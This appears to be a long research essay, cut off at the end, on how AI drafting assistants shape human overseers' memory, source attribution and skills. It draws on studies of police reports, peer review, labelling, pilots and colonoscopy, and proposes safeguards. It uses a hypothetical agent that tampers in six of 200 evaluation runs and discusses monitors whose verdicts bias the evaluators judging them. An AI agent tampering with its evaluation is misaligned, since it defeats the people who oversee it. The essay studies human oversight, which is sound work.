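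No published experiment appears to have tested officers' memory of an incident after they read an AI draft. The closest is *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), in which 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information, and then took memory tests. The false information worsened their memory of the incident and affected how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

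Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage of the incident. They call these "largely effective" in their journal abstract but describe only "partial protection" in a conference abstract. The safeguards evidently helped, though it is unclear how much.

The participants had only read about the incident, so they probably had fewer details to check the false report against than an officer who was there would have. They also did not have to sign the report. Because every report came from an AI, the experiment shows that false details can distort memory, but not whether they distort it more when an AI supplies them. An evaluator's memory of the six logs may be distorted in the same way if the assistant's draft describes one of them wrongly. Checking the draft for errors with the logs open should offer some protection.

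Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports with invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The Federation of American Scientists says the officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, but it gives no figures. The officers had no training in editing AI text, and the reports did not describe incidents they had attended on duty. The exercise therefore shows how well people check an unfamiliar report, but not how a draft affects their memory.

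Poor memory can also make someone check a draft badly. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that officers are unlikely to correct mistakes in AI transcripts of interviews with victims, because nobody remembers a whole conversation and comparing the transcript with the recording takes a long time. The concern is plausible, though the paper did not measure how many mistakes officers corrected. An evaluator who relies on memory to check the assistant's summary of 200 runs faces the same problem, and could miss errors even without forgetting anything more.

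### Keeping the AI's first draft

A record of what the AI wrote would let people check later where a sentence came from, but Draft One did not keep one. Stanley quotes an Axon executive who said "we don't store the original draft, and that's by design", because storing it would create "disclosure headaches" for the company's customers. The digital rights group EFF points out that without such a record, nobody can tell whether officers edit the drafts meaningfully or simply approve them.

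California's Senate Bill 524 requires police agencies to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the official report. A California State Senate press release presents the bill as a way to make reports more transparent and accurate. The bill's rules, in Penal Code section 13663, require an AI-assisted report to name the program and say that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are correct. The agency must also record who used the AI and any footage it used. An unsigned AI draft does not count as the officer's statement.

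These rules should help with source memory. An officer who can't remember whether they or the AI first mentioned the colour of a car can compare the first draft with the final report. The comparison is less useful for judging how well the officer checked the report, because an officer may leave a sentence unchanged after checking it carefully or without checking it at all. It also can't show whether reading the draft changed the officer's memory, since the law does not require a record of what the officer remembered beforehand.

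The Federation of American Scientists leaves it to police departments to decide whether officers should write down their own observations first. Some evidence suggests that the order matters, though it concerns footage rather than AI drafts. Drawing on a field experiment, researchers writing for the policing website Police1 say that reports can improve when officers write them first and then revise them with the footage. They recommend keeping the original version and marking what the officer changed because of the footage.

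AI drafts may also leave more errors in the finished report. The ACLU describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, rated 80 police reports without knowing that officers had drafted 20 of them with Draft One. When asked to pick out the AI-assisted reports, they did no better than chance, but they rated these reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile (d of roughly 0.36). Ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably.

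The evidence on accuracy is suggestive but fairly weak. It had a p-value of 0.038, and accuracy was one of five qualities the officers rated. If AI made no difference and the five ratings were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The ratings also describe how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, which may differ from how well they matched the events.

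The drafts do not seem to save much time either. The first randomised trial of AI police reports found that officers who used AI took as long as officers who wrote unaided. The officers who used AI may have checked their drafts thoroughly, but the equal times do not show whether they did.

### Comments on reviews of research papers

In the largest experiment on AI-assisted reviewing, reviewers wrote their reviews before getting help from the AI. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, studied almost 45,000 reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI research conference. They randomly selected half of the reviews to receive AI comments about an hour after submission. The comments could include requests to be more specific, pointers to a part of the paper that answered a reviewer's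 question, or objections to unprofessional remarks, and reviewers could ignore them.

Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% later updated their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Reviewers who updated after receiving comments added an average of 80 words. In a blind comparison of 100 revised reviews with their first versions, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, this sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the 89% figure does not describe reviewers in general.

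The comments seem to have changed how reviewers explained their judgments more than the judgments themselves. The change in average scores before the authors replied did not differ significantly between the two groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for comments and 30.8% for the others, also not a significant difference.

After submitting their reviews, reviewers had to respond to the authors' objections, much as the evaluator has to answer the colleague. Reviewers selected to receive comments wrote slightly longer replies, averaging 116 words compared with 110 for the others, but the authors had also sent them longer responses, so they had more to reply to. Thakkar and colleagues did not test whether the comments helped reviewers remember or defend their reviews.

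The order of work probably protected the reviewers' understanding, because they had read the paper and reached a view before the AI commented. Thakkar and colleagues also designed the system not to add new ideas to a review. Even so, some reviewers adopted its wording. One had objected that a paper applied its method only to image classification. The AI suggested asking the authors how the method might work on other visual tasks and what difficulties would arise. The reviewer copied both questions into the review word for word, and then had to judge the authors' answers.

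An AI critique could influence a reviewer more if they read it before forming a view. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study suggesting that a detailed AI critique covers a lot of evidence but also affects which issues human supervisors attend to. An evaluator who starts from the assistant's list of concerns might therefore examine each one thoroughly but not think of any others.

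### Suggested labels

Evaluators often need to sort material into categories, for example marking each run of an agent as tampering, honest or unclear. AI can suggest the categories for a person to accept or correct. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online workers on how such suggestions affect people's answers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

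Among people who worked without help, a majority agreed on 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The figure stayed within that range when people were told that the suggestions came from an AI. With suggestions highlighted in advance, all five people agreed on 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% without help. Researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as a sign that their labels are reliable, but here it rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions.

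The suggestions also changed how common one motive appeared in the conversations. Without help, annotators found only four excerpts in which people said they based their vaccination decisions on data, but with GPT-4's suggestions they found 19. Someone who read only the second set of labels would think this motive was fairly common.

When the workers had suggestions, they were more confident in their answers and said they understood the task better. But they did no better or worse on questions that checked their basic understanding, which people failed about 12% of the time.

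People spent 54 seconds on each excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. Some of the extra time went on rating how helpful the suggestions were, but there is no sign that people rushed, so inattention doesn't obviously explain how often they adopted the suggestions. They may have read the excerpt carefully and then found the suggested label reasonable because they had seen it first. This would be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial suggestion. People who write with an opinionated assistant drift towards its views in a similar way.

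The experiment had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it cannot show that people's judgments got worse. GPT-4 may have noticed themes that some annotators overlooked. The annotators also had no special knowledge of the subject, whereas an evaluator who has spent a week on the logs might reject more of the suggestions.

A harder problem arises when people use such labels to judge the AI that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds labels that people did not choose or misses labels that they did. The same set of GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

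Suppose a laboratory tests how well an automated monitor detects tampering. If evaluators see the monitor's verdict before giving their own, they may agree with it more often, making the monitor seem more accurate than it is. This can happen even if the evaluators remember every run perfectly, because the verdict influenced their judgments at the time.

### Critiques that help people find errors

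AI can also help people find errors they would otherwise miss. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of texts, and people who read these critiques found more flaws in the summaries. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code and was trained partly on code into which people had inserted errors. It caught more errors than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many errors as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

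More recent work suggests that the benefit depends on what the AI shows people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of combining people and AI to check facts in AI answers. Having each rate the answers separately, then using the AI's confidence to decide whose rating to accept, worked better than relying on either alone. Giving people an AI assistant also made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. If evaluators respond similarly, an assistant that lists relevant passages in the logs may be safer than one that gives a verdict on whether the agent tampered.

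The same paper cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people find it harder to add value when the AI performs better than they do. They then need to recognise when the AI is wrong, and may overrule it when it is right.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) found less benefit from AI help. In two studies, people judged answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. None of the tested forms of help had an overall advantage. In one study, arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong. In the other, people became more confident in the AI's answers, even wrong ones, after researching them online.

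These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of leading AI laboratories using such methods in production. The results therefore come from tests, and the participants did not have to deal with the consequences of their verdicts for long.

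### Catching an error now and catching it later

An evaluator who uses an AI critique to find an error improves the report, even if they remember little of it afterwards. But the critique may not help them answer the colleague's new question three weeks later. The experiments on critiques measured how well people judged work while they had help, and do not appear to have retested them without it.

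Both abilities affect how many errors remain in the end. If a draft contains *N* errors, the evaluator catches a share *s* of them before signing and later catches a share *q* of those that are left:

errors remaining = N × (1 − s) × (1 − q)

Suppose a draft contains ten errors (the numbers here are invented). An evaluator working alone catches 40% before signing and half of the rest later, so three errors remain (10 × 0.6 × 0.5). An evaluator with an AI critique catches 70% before signing, but understands the report less well and later catches only 20% of the rest. That leaves 2.4 errors on average (10 × 0.3 × 0.8), so the critique would be worth having even though it made the evaluator much worse at finding errors later.

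But if the critique raised the share of errors caught before signing from 40% to only 50%, four errors would remain (10 × 0.5 × 0.8), and the evaluator would have done better alone. No study appears to have measured both shares for the same people, so nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

The errors that remain may also be harder to find, because the AI missed them too. Asking it again when the colleague comes back would probably not help. At that point the report depends on the evaluator's own understanding, or on someone else who reads the log.

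A critique doesn't have to weaken that understanding. If the assistant points out that the instructions in run 143 were clear, the evaluator has a reason to reread the log and will probably remember what they found. If the assistant supplies a corrected sentence, the evaluator can accept it without opening the log. Both critiques could remove the same error before the evaluator signs, but the first is more likely to help them answer questions later. This fits the finding that programmers who asked an AI for explanations tended to understand more than those who only asked for code, though nobody has tested this with critiques.

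### Inattention and forgetting

A physician who overlooks a blood clot in a draft makes the mistake during the check, so forgetting cannot explain it. They may have skimmed the text, trusted the AI or lacked the knowledge to see the problem. But an evaluator who cannot explain a finding three weeks after signing may have forgotten it or never understood it, and someone who meets them only then cannot tell which.

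Most studies of people at work, and of people doing similar tasks, leave this question open because they did not test memory:

| Study | Comparison | What people could check against | Memory tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | None without AI | The patient's message and medical knowledge | No |
| Spearing and colleagues | Accurate or misleading AI report | A summary from the day before, or footage | Yes |
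| Thakkar and colleagues | AI comments or none | The research paper | No |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Suggested labels or none | The excerpt | No |

The experiment by Spearing and colleagues is the exception. Its participants had taken in an accurate account, then remembered it less well after reading a false one. An evaluator who read the logs carefully and then only glanced at the draft could have their memory of the logs impaired in the same way, which is a third possibility besides inattention and ordinary forgetting.

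Testing people twice, as in the experiment with students who programmed with ChatGPT, would help separate these explanations. If evaluators could not explain the findings on the day they signed, forgetting over the next three weeks would not be the main problem. No comparable result appears to exist for doctors, police officers or reviewers.

Axon's Draft One has an optional safeguard that inserts silly sentences into a report, such as a mention of a flying squirrel, to see whether the officer removes them. Axon's chief executive said that most police agencies did not want to use it, according to Stanley. Deleting the squirrel shows that the officer read that sentence. The officer might still miss a plausible but false statement that a suspect held a knife, and the deletion doesn't show what they will remember in court.

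## Loss of skill over months and years

An evaluator who forgets the argument in one report can rebuild it from the logs, but losing the ability to judge logs well prevents this for every report. A colleague's question about last month's report will usually reveal that the evaluator has forgotten it, but lost skill shows up only when the evaluator has to judge new logs without the assistant, which may rarely happen.

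There is strong evidence that skills fade when people stop using them. The evidence that working with AI weakens skills is much thinner, and no study appears to have followed AI overseers long enough to see whether they get worse at the job. The closest evidence comes from pilots, doctors and programmers.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong, so taking over requires more skill than normal operation. But operators now get hardly any practice, so an expert who has only watched the system for years may be a beginner again.

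Operators also gradually lose their understanding of the plant. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack their skills. A laboratory could have the same problem if its senior evaluators learned to read logs before they had AI assistants and its new ones did not.

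Watching a system that seldom fails is also hard. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, an evaluator may approve 200 run summaries in a row without taking them in.

Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The task is easier for an evaluator, who can reread the logs at leisure, than for a plant operator, who may have only minutes. But evaluators also get less practice as AI systems improve. They have a few cases to learn from when an agent tampers in 6 of 200 runs, but almost none when it tampers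 once in 10,000.

Bainbridge argued from examples and earlier studies, and did not measure how quickly operators lose their skills.

### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled results from 53 articles about people who had learned something and then stopped using it. On average, performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations. According to the paper's summary, the loss was almost nothing within a day and 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year.

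A loss of that size means the average person scored lower after the break than about 92% of people had before it. Arthur and colleagues wrongly describe this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which makes it sound like a loss of about 8%.

The detailed results also give a loss of 1.27 for breaks of more than a year, not the 1.4 in the summary, and that estimate comes from only three data points. The loss didn't rise steadily with longer breaks. It was about 1.0 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.39 after three to six months. People are unlikely to have regained skills they weren't using, so the studies must have differed in other ways, such as the task. Half of the data points came from breaks of a week or less, and 88% came from laboratory studies.

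Performance fell more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than on physical ones (0.75). It also fell more in accuracy (1.00) than in speed (0.32). Reviewing logs is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most, so an evaluator's skill is probably the kind that fades easily. But Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the break, and an evaluator who reads AI drafts every day probably does some rehearsing.

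Two other meta-analyses suggest slower or smaller losses. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports and estimates that after about 6.5 months without practice, people lose half the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months, half the speed. It covers only skills that involve movement, though. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which is closer to office work, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear link between the loss and the length of the break.

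All these figures describe people who stopped using a skill completely. An evaluator who drafts with AI still does part of the work, so any loss should be slower and mainly affect the parts the assistant has taken over.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are in a similar position, because they fly often but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

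The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, apart from some lapses in controlling speed. Yet only two said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows pilots how to steer.

They did worse at the thinking tasks. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, they made these errors:

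| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot finished the exercise without a significant error. The others generally remembered how to operate the equipment, but their more serious errors happened when they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

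The researchers also disabled the warning system and made some instruments fail. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An evaluator might likewise notice that one log looks odd but be out of the habit of comparing it with others before accepting the assistant's explanation.

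Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills better. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But with only 16 pilots, the size of the correlation is uncertain, and weaker navigators may be more prone to daydreaming.

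Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment cannot show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that did test pilots twice. Researchers trained them to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still control the aircraft well but had become significantly worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures and spotting abnormal situations.

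### Colonoscopies in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether doctors did worse without AI after they had started using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on.

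The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
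| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that the heavier workload could have caused the drop. The additional patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not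 remove the drop, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking for growths, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing. Every centre in the study used AI at some point, so the study cannot show how much detection would have changed without it.

The detection rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, so a few people may account for much of the drop. Centres with higher rates at the start also saw larger drops, which can happen by chance when unusually good results return to normal. On average, the doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

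Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, the change took only about three months, and they still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time, although they say this to rule out causes other than AI. They suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it.

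That would be a change of habit, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. An evaluator who has stopped looking closely may only need a reminder, but one who can no longer tell tampering from a harmless edit needs retraining.

A longer study found no such drop in detection and no evidence of lost skill. It followed doctors at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. In a reply published in February 2026, the researchers agreed that people should interpret this result cautiously, and said that only large, long-term studies could show whether AI in colonoscopy affects patients' health. Because one study found a drop and the other did not, it remains unclear whether AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas on their own.

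### What workers say about their own skills

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). The participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each one and how much effort it took. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more.

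Lee and colleagues' survey doesn't show that AI made anyone worse at thinking, because they asked about effort at one point in time, not about skill. People may also trust AI more on easy tasks that need little thought. But they also found that people were moving from doing tasks to overseeing them, the change that worried Bainbridge.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). They are closer to overseers than most people in this research, because much of their work is checking AI-written code. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job. Some worried that they were losing skills, or no longer learning how a system works by trying to fix it.

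Anthropic calls one of these concerns the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on it too much. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely on important tasks than about being unable to work alone. Others were relaxed about losing skills. One was sure it was happening but said "I just don't need them anymore!" and thought the skills would come back if needed.

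The survey was not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of the company's own product. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond. An analysis of 200,000 records of people working with Claude avoids these problems, but it measures how much people delegated rather than whether they kept their skills. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2.

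*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources on how software teams lose their understanding of what they build. Most were articles by practitioners, and some were company posts or preprints. Several described a loss of skill. One listed warning signs such as finding it easy to add features but oddly hard to fix a function from six months earlier, or pasting an error message into a chat without first guessing the cause. A similar sign for an evaluator might be asking the assistant why a run looks odd before coming up with any explanation of their own.

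The review cannot show how common these problems are. People worried about their skills are probably more likely to write about them, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately did not count how often each problem came up. Some sources also repeat one another. The review quotes an article as evidence that developers become less able to supervise AI, but its wording is almost identical to Anthropic's description of the paradox of supervision, so the article adds little independent support.

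Self-reports are particularly weak evidence about lost skill, because people notice that they are out of practice mainly when they struggle to do something alone. Someone who always has an assistant may never notice the loss. Others may feel rusty but still do well when tested. Reports of recent practice can also mislead. In the simulator, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the other pilots.

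### Which skills can safely lapse

An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) asks whether it matters if people's basic skills fade while they get more done with better results. Often the loss doesn't matter. Some of Anthropic's engineers compare AI to newer programming languages, which spared most programmers from managing memory by hand. Most programmers no longer understand memory management in depth and rarely need to.

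The comparison has limits, because a programming language handles memory by fixed rules that specialists have tested for years, while an AI assistant may read the same log differently on a second reading. Evaluators can therefore safely lose a skill only if they have another way to catch the AI's mistakes. They don't need to do long division, because they can check with a calculator that 6 out of 200 is 3%. They could forget how to write a log search and still test the assistant's script on a few logs in which they already know what happened. But they have no similar way to check the assistant's answer when the question is whether an unfamiliar action counts as tampering.

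Loss of skill can also make it hard to tell how much AI helps. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they didn't, so AI seemed to help by about three percentage points. But before AI arrived, the same doctors had found them in 28.4%, so they may have been doing worse even with its help. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, and the patients may have differed. Still, a laboratory could overestimate an assistant's value if it compared its evaluators with and without AI only after they had relied on the assistant for a year, because by then they might have become worse at working alone.

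Skills may come back with practice, as the Anthropic employee expected. That may help an evaluator who has three weeks to prepare for a colleague's question, but not one who must answer the same afternoon. The evaluator also has to notice the loss before starting to practice.

### When the AI is itself under review

An evaluator can often let an AI take over a task if someone can check the AI. When the evaluator is the one checking, the skills they most need to keep are the ones used for checking, especially if the assistant runs on the model under review.

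To answer the colleague's question, the evaluator has to read a raw log and tell tampering from an innocent file change. They also need to think of explanations the assistant did not offer, such as the possibility that the agent tampered in the six runs because it was running out of time, and the ambiguous instructions were a coincidence. They then have to work out which logs could rule that out, notice if the draft omits those logs, and decide whether the evidence supports "only" or just "mainly".

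These are thinking tasks, much like the ones the pilots found difficult. Skills such as writing tidy summaries and remembering programming commands matter less, because an evaluator who has lost them will work more slowly without an assistant but can still reach a sound verdict.

An assistant can also take away practice without drafting any of the report. Suppose it screens the 200 runs and passes on only the ten that look suspicious. The evaluator still judges every difficult case but no longer reads the ordinary runs, which show how a well-behaved agent handles an ambiguous instruction. After a year, the evaluator may find it harder to tell whether a flagged run is unusual, and would have little chance of spotting a kind of tampering that the assistant doesn't flag.

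New evaluators may never acquire these skills. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) cites research suggesting that non-experts lack the grounding to judge what an AI contributes. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library fell furthest behind those who learned without it on questions about finding errors. One senior engineer at Anthropic felt fairly safe from losing skills because they had learned to program "the hard way", but thought that someone earlier in their career would need a deliberate effort to keep improving.

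Tavantzis and colleagues note that gaps in one person's understanding need not be a problem if someone else on the team can fill them. A laboratory with a few evaluators who learned the work by hand can therefore manage for some time, because those evaluators can recheck doubtful verdicts and teach the others. The laboratory may not discover how much it depended on these evaluators until they leave.

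## Ways of working that keep the overseer's understanding

A laboratory can protect its evaluators' understanding by changing when they use an assistant, how the assistant behaves, what records they keep and who questions them before they sign. These measures address different steps in the suspected causal chain. An evaluator can check a record to see who proposed a conclusion, for example, but the record won't help them explain that conclusion. Researchers have tested some of the measures on students, novice programmers and online workers, but apparently not on people who oversee AI for a living.

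### Writing the verdict before seeing a draft

The simplest change is to think first and use AI afterwards. Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, asked 196 university students to improve a product and then, without ChatGPT, to invent one. For the first task, one group worked alone, another used ChatGPT freely, and a third had to come up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve and evaluate them. The students who used ChatGPT freely mostly told it to produce the solutions. Their improvements were the most creative, but the students who had thought first did best on the second task.

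An evaluator needs some creativity to think of other explanations for the six tampered runs, but also has to remember and weigh evidence. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) came closer to testing this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 online participants played city councillors deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company in return for its help with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They then summarised as many documents as they could from memory.

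Participants had either 30 minutes, which was plenty, or 10, which was too little. They could use a chatbot with access to all the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments of how trustworthy those documents were, and lost points for mistakes.

| Chatbot available | Essay score (30 min) | Documents recalled (30 min) | Essay score (10 min) | Documents recalled (10 min) |
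|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Throughout | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Last third | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Never | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

With 30 minutes, people who started alone wrote better essays on average, though no difference between any two groups was statistically reliable. With ten minutes, the order reversed, and people who got the chatbot only at the end did reliably worse than those who had it from the start. An evaluator whose report is due in an hour may therefore write a better one by starting with the assistant.

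The memory results support thinking first less strongly. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one fewer document than those who never had it. Those who got it late fell in between, but the experiment cannot show that they remembered more than those who had it from the start.

Getting the chatbot late made people's arguments more balanced. Among people given 30 minutes, those who never had it wrote more one-sided essays than those who got it at the end, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added an average of about two arguments for it once they could use the chatbot.

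Thinking first doesn't always help people learn, however. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes three experiments from 2022 in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who decided first and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who only found out whether they were right. People did learn from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. After writing a verdict, an evaluator might therefore do better to ask the assistant for logs that count against that verdict than to ask for the assistant's own.

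Before opening the assistant, the evaluator would write a short note giving their verdict, the reasons for it, the logs they have read and what would change their mind. The note would also help with source confusion, because it shows which ideas the evaluator had before the assistant proposed any. If the assistant's draft changes "mainly" to "only", the evaluator can check the wording against the note instead of relying on memory.

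### Assistants that leave more to the writer

Other remedies are meant to make AI-assisted text feel more like the writer's own. In the *Who Owns the Text?* experiment, 176 people wrote a business email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. On a seven-point scale, they felt about 1.0 points less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and about 0.85 points less of the letter. Some of the drop may come from the tasks themselves, since people may feel less attached to a proposal than to an email. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the AI imitated a sample of their earlier writing, which raised their sense of ownership by about 0.4 points.

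Writing longer prompts also helps. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), people wrote short stories themselves or prompted an AI to write them. Those who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories, and their comments suggest they had thought more about the plot.

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) tested interfaces that made short prompts tedious to submit. Unless users wrote at least 150 words, they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership, but also more frustration. Everyone used the ordinary interface first, so practice may explain part of the change. In a second experiment, AI suggestions for expanding the prompts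 made them longer still but did not increase ownership, which suggests that the ideas people come up with themselves matter more than the number of words.

None of these experiments counted errors, so they cannot show whether people who feel more ownership check more carefully. *Who Owns the Text?* gives reason to doubt that they do. Having the AI imitate people's style made them feel more ownership and accept more AI text, but did not significantly change how often they edited.

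People can misjudge how much an edited AI draft sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows. The participants thought the edited drafts were as true to their own style as texts they had written alone, but on a computer measure of style, the drafts were closer to AI writing than to the participants' own.

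An assistant that imitates an overseer's style might do harm, because it removes a clue to which sentences came from the AI, and people tend to judge an argument less strictly when they think it is their own. Having the overseer write longer prompts is safer, because an overseer who has to set out the findings and reasons does some of the thinking, whether or not the report then feels like theirs.

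An assistant could also show people how much they delegate. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 704 people. Participants practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without one. Between exercises, some saw how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills. Others earned ten points for a correct answer with little or no help, but only one if they had asked for the complete solution.

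The feedback cut the odds of asking for complete solutions by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and improved test results (odds ratio 1.51). Someone who would otherwise get 60% of the questions right would get about 69% with that improvement. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. A laboratory could copy the feedback by telling evaluators each month how many findings they had asked the assistant to write from scratch. But working with fractions is much simpler than reading logs, and the experiment did not follow people for months.

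### Records of prompts, drafts and checks

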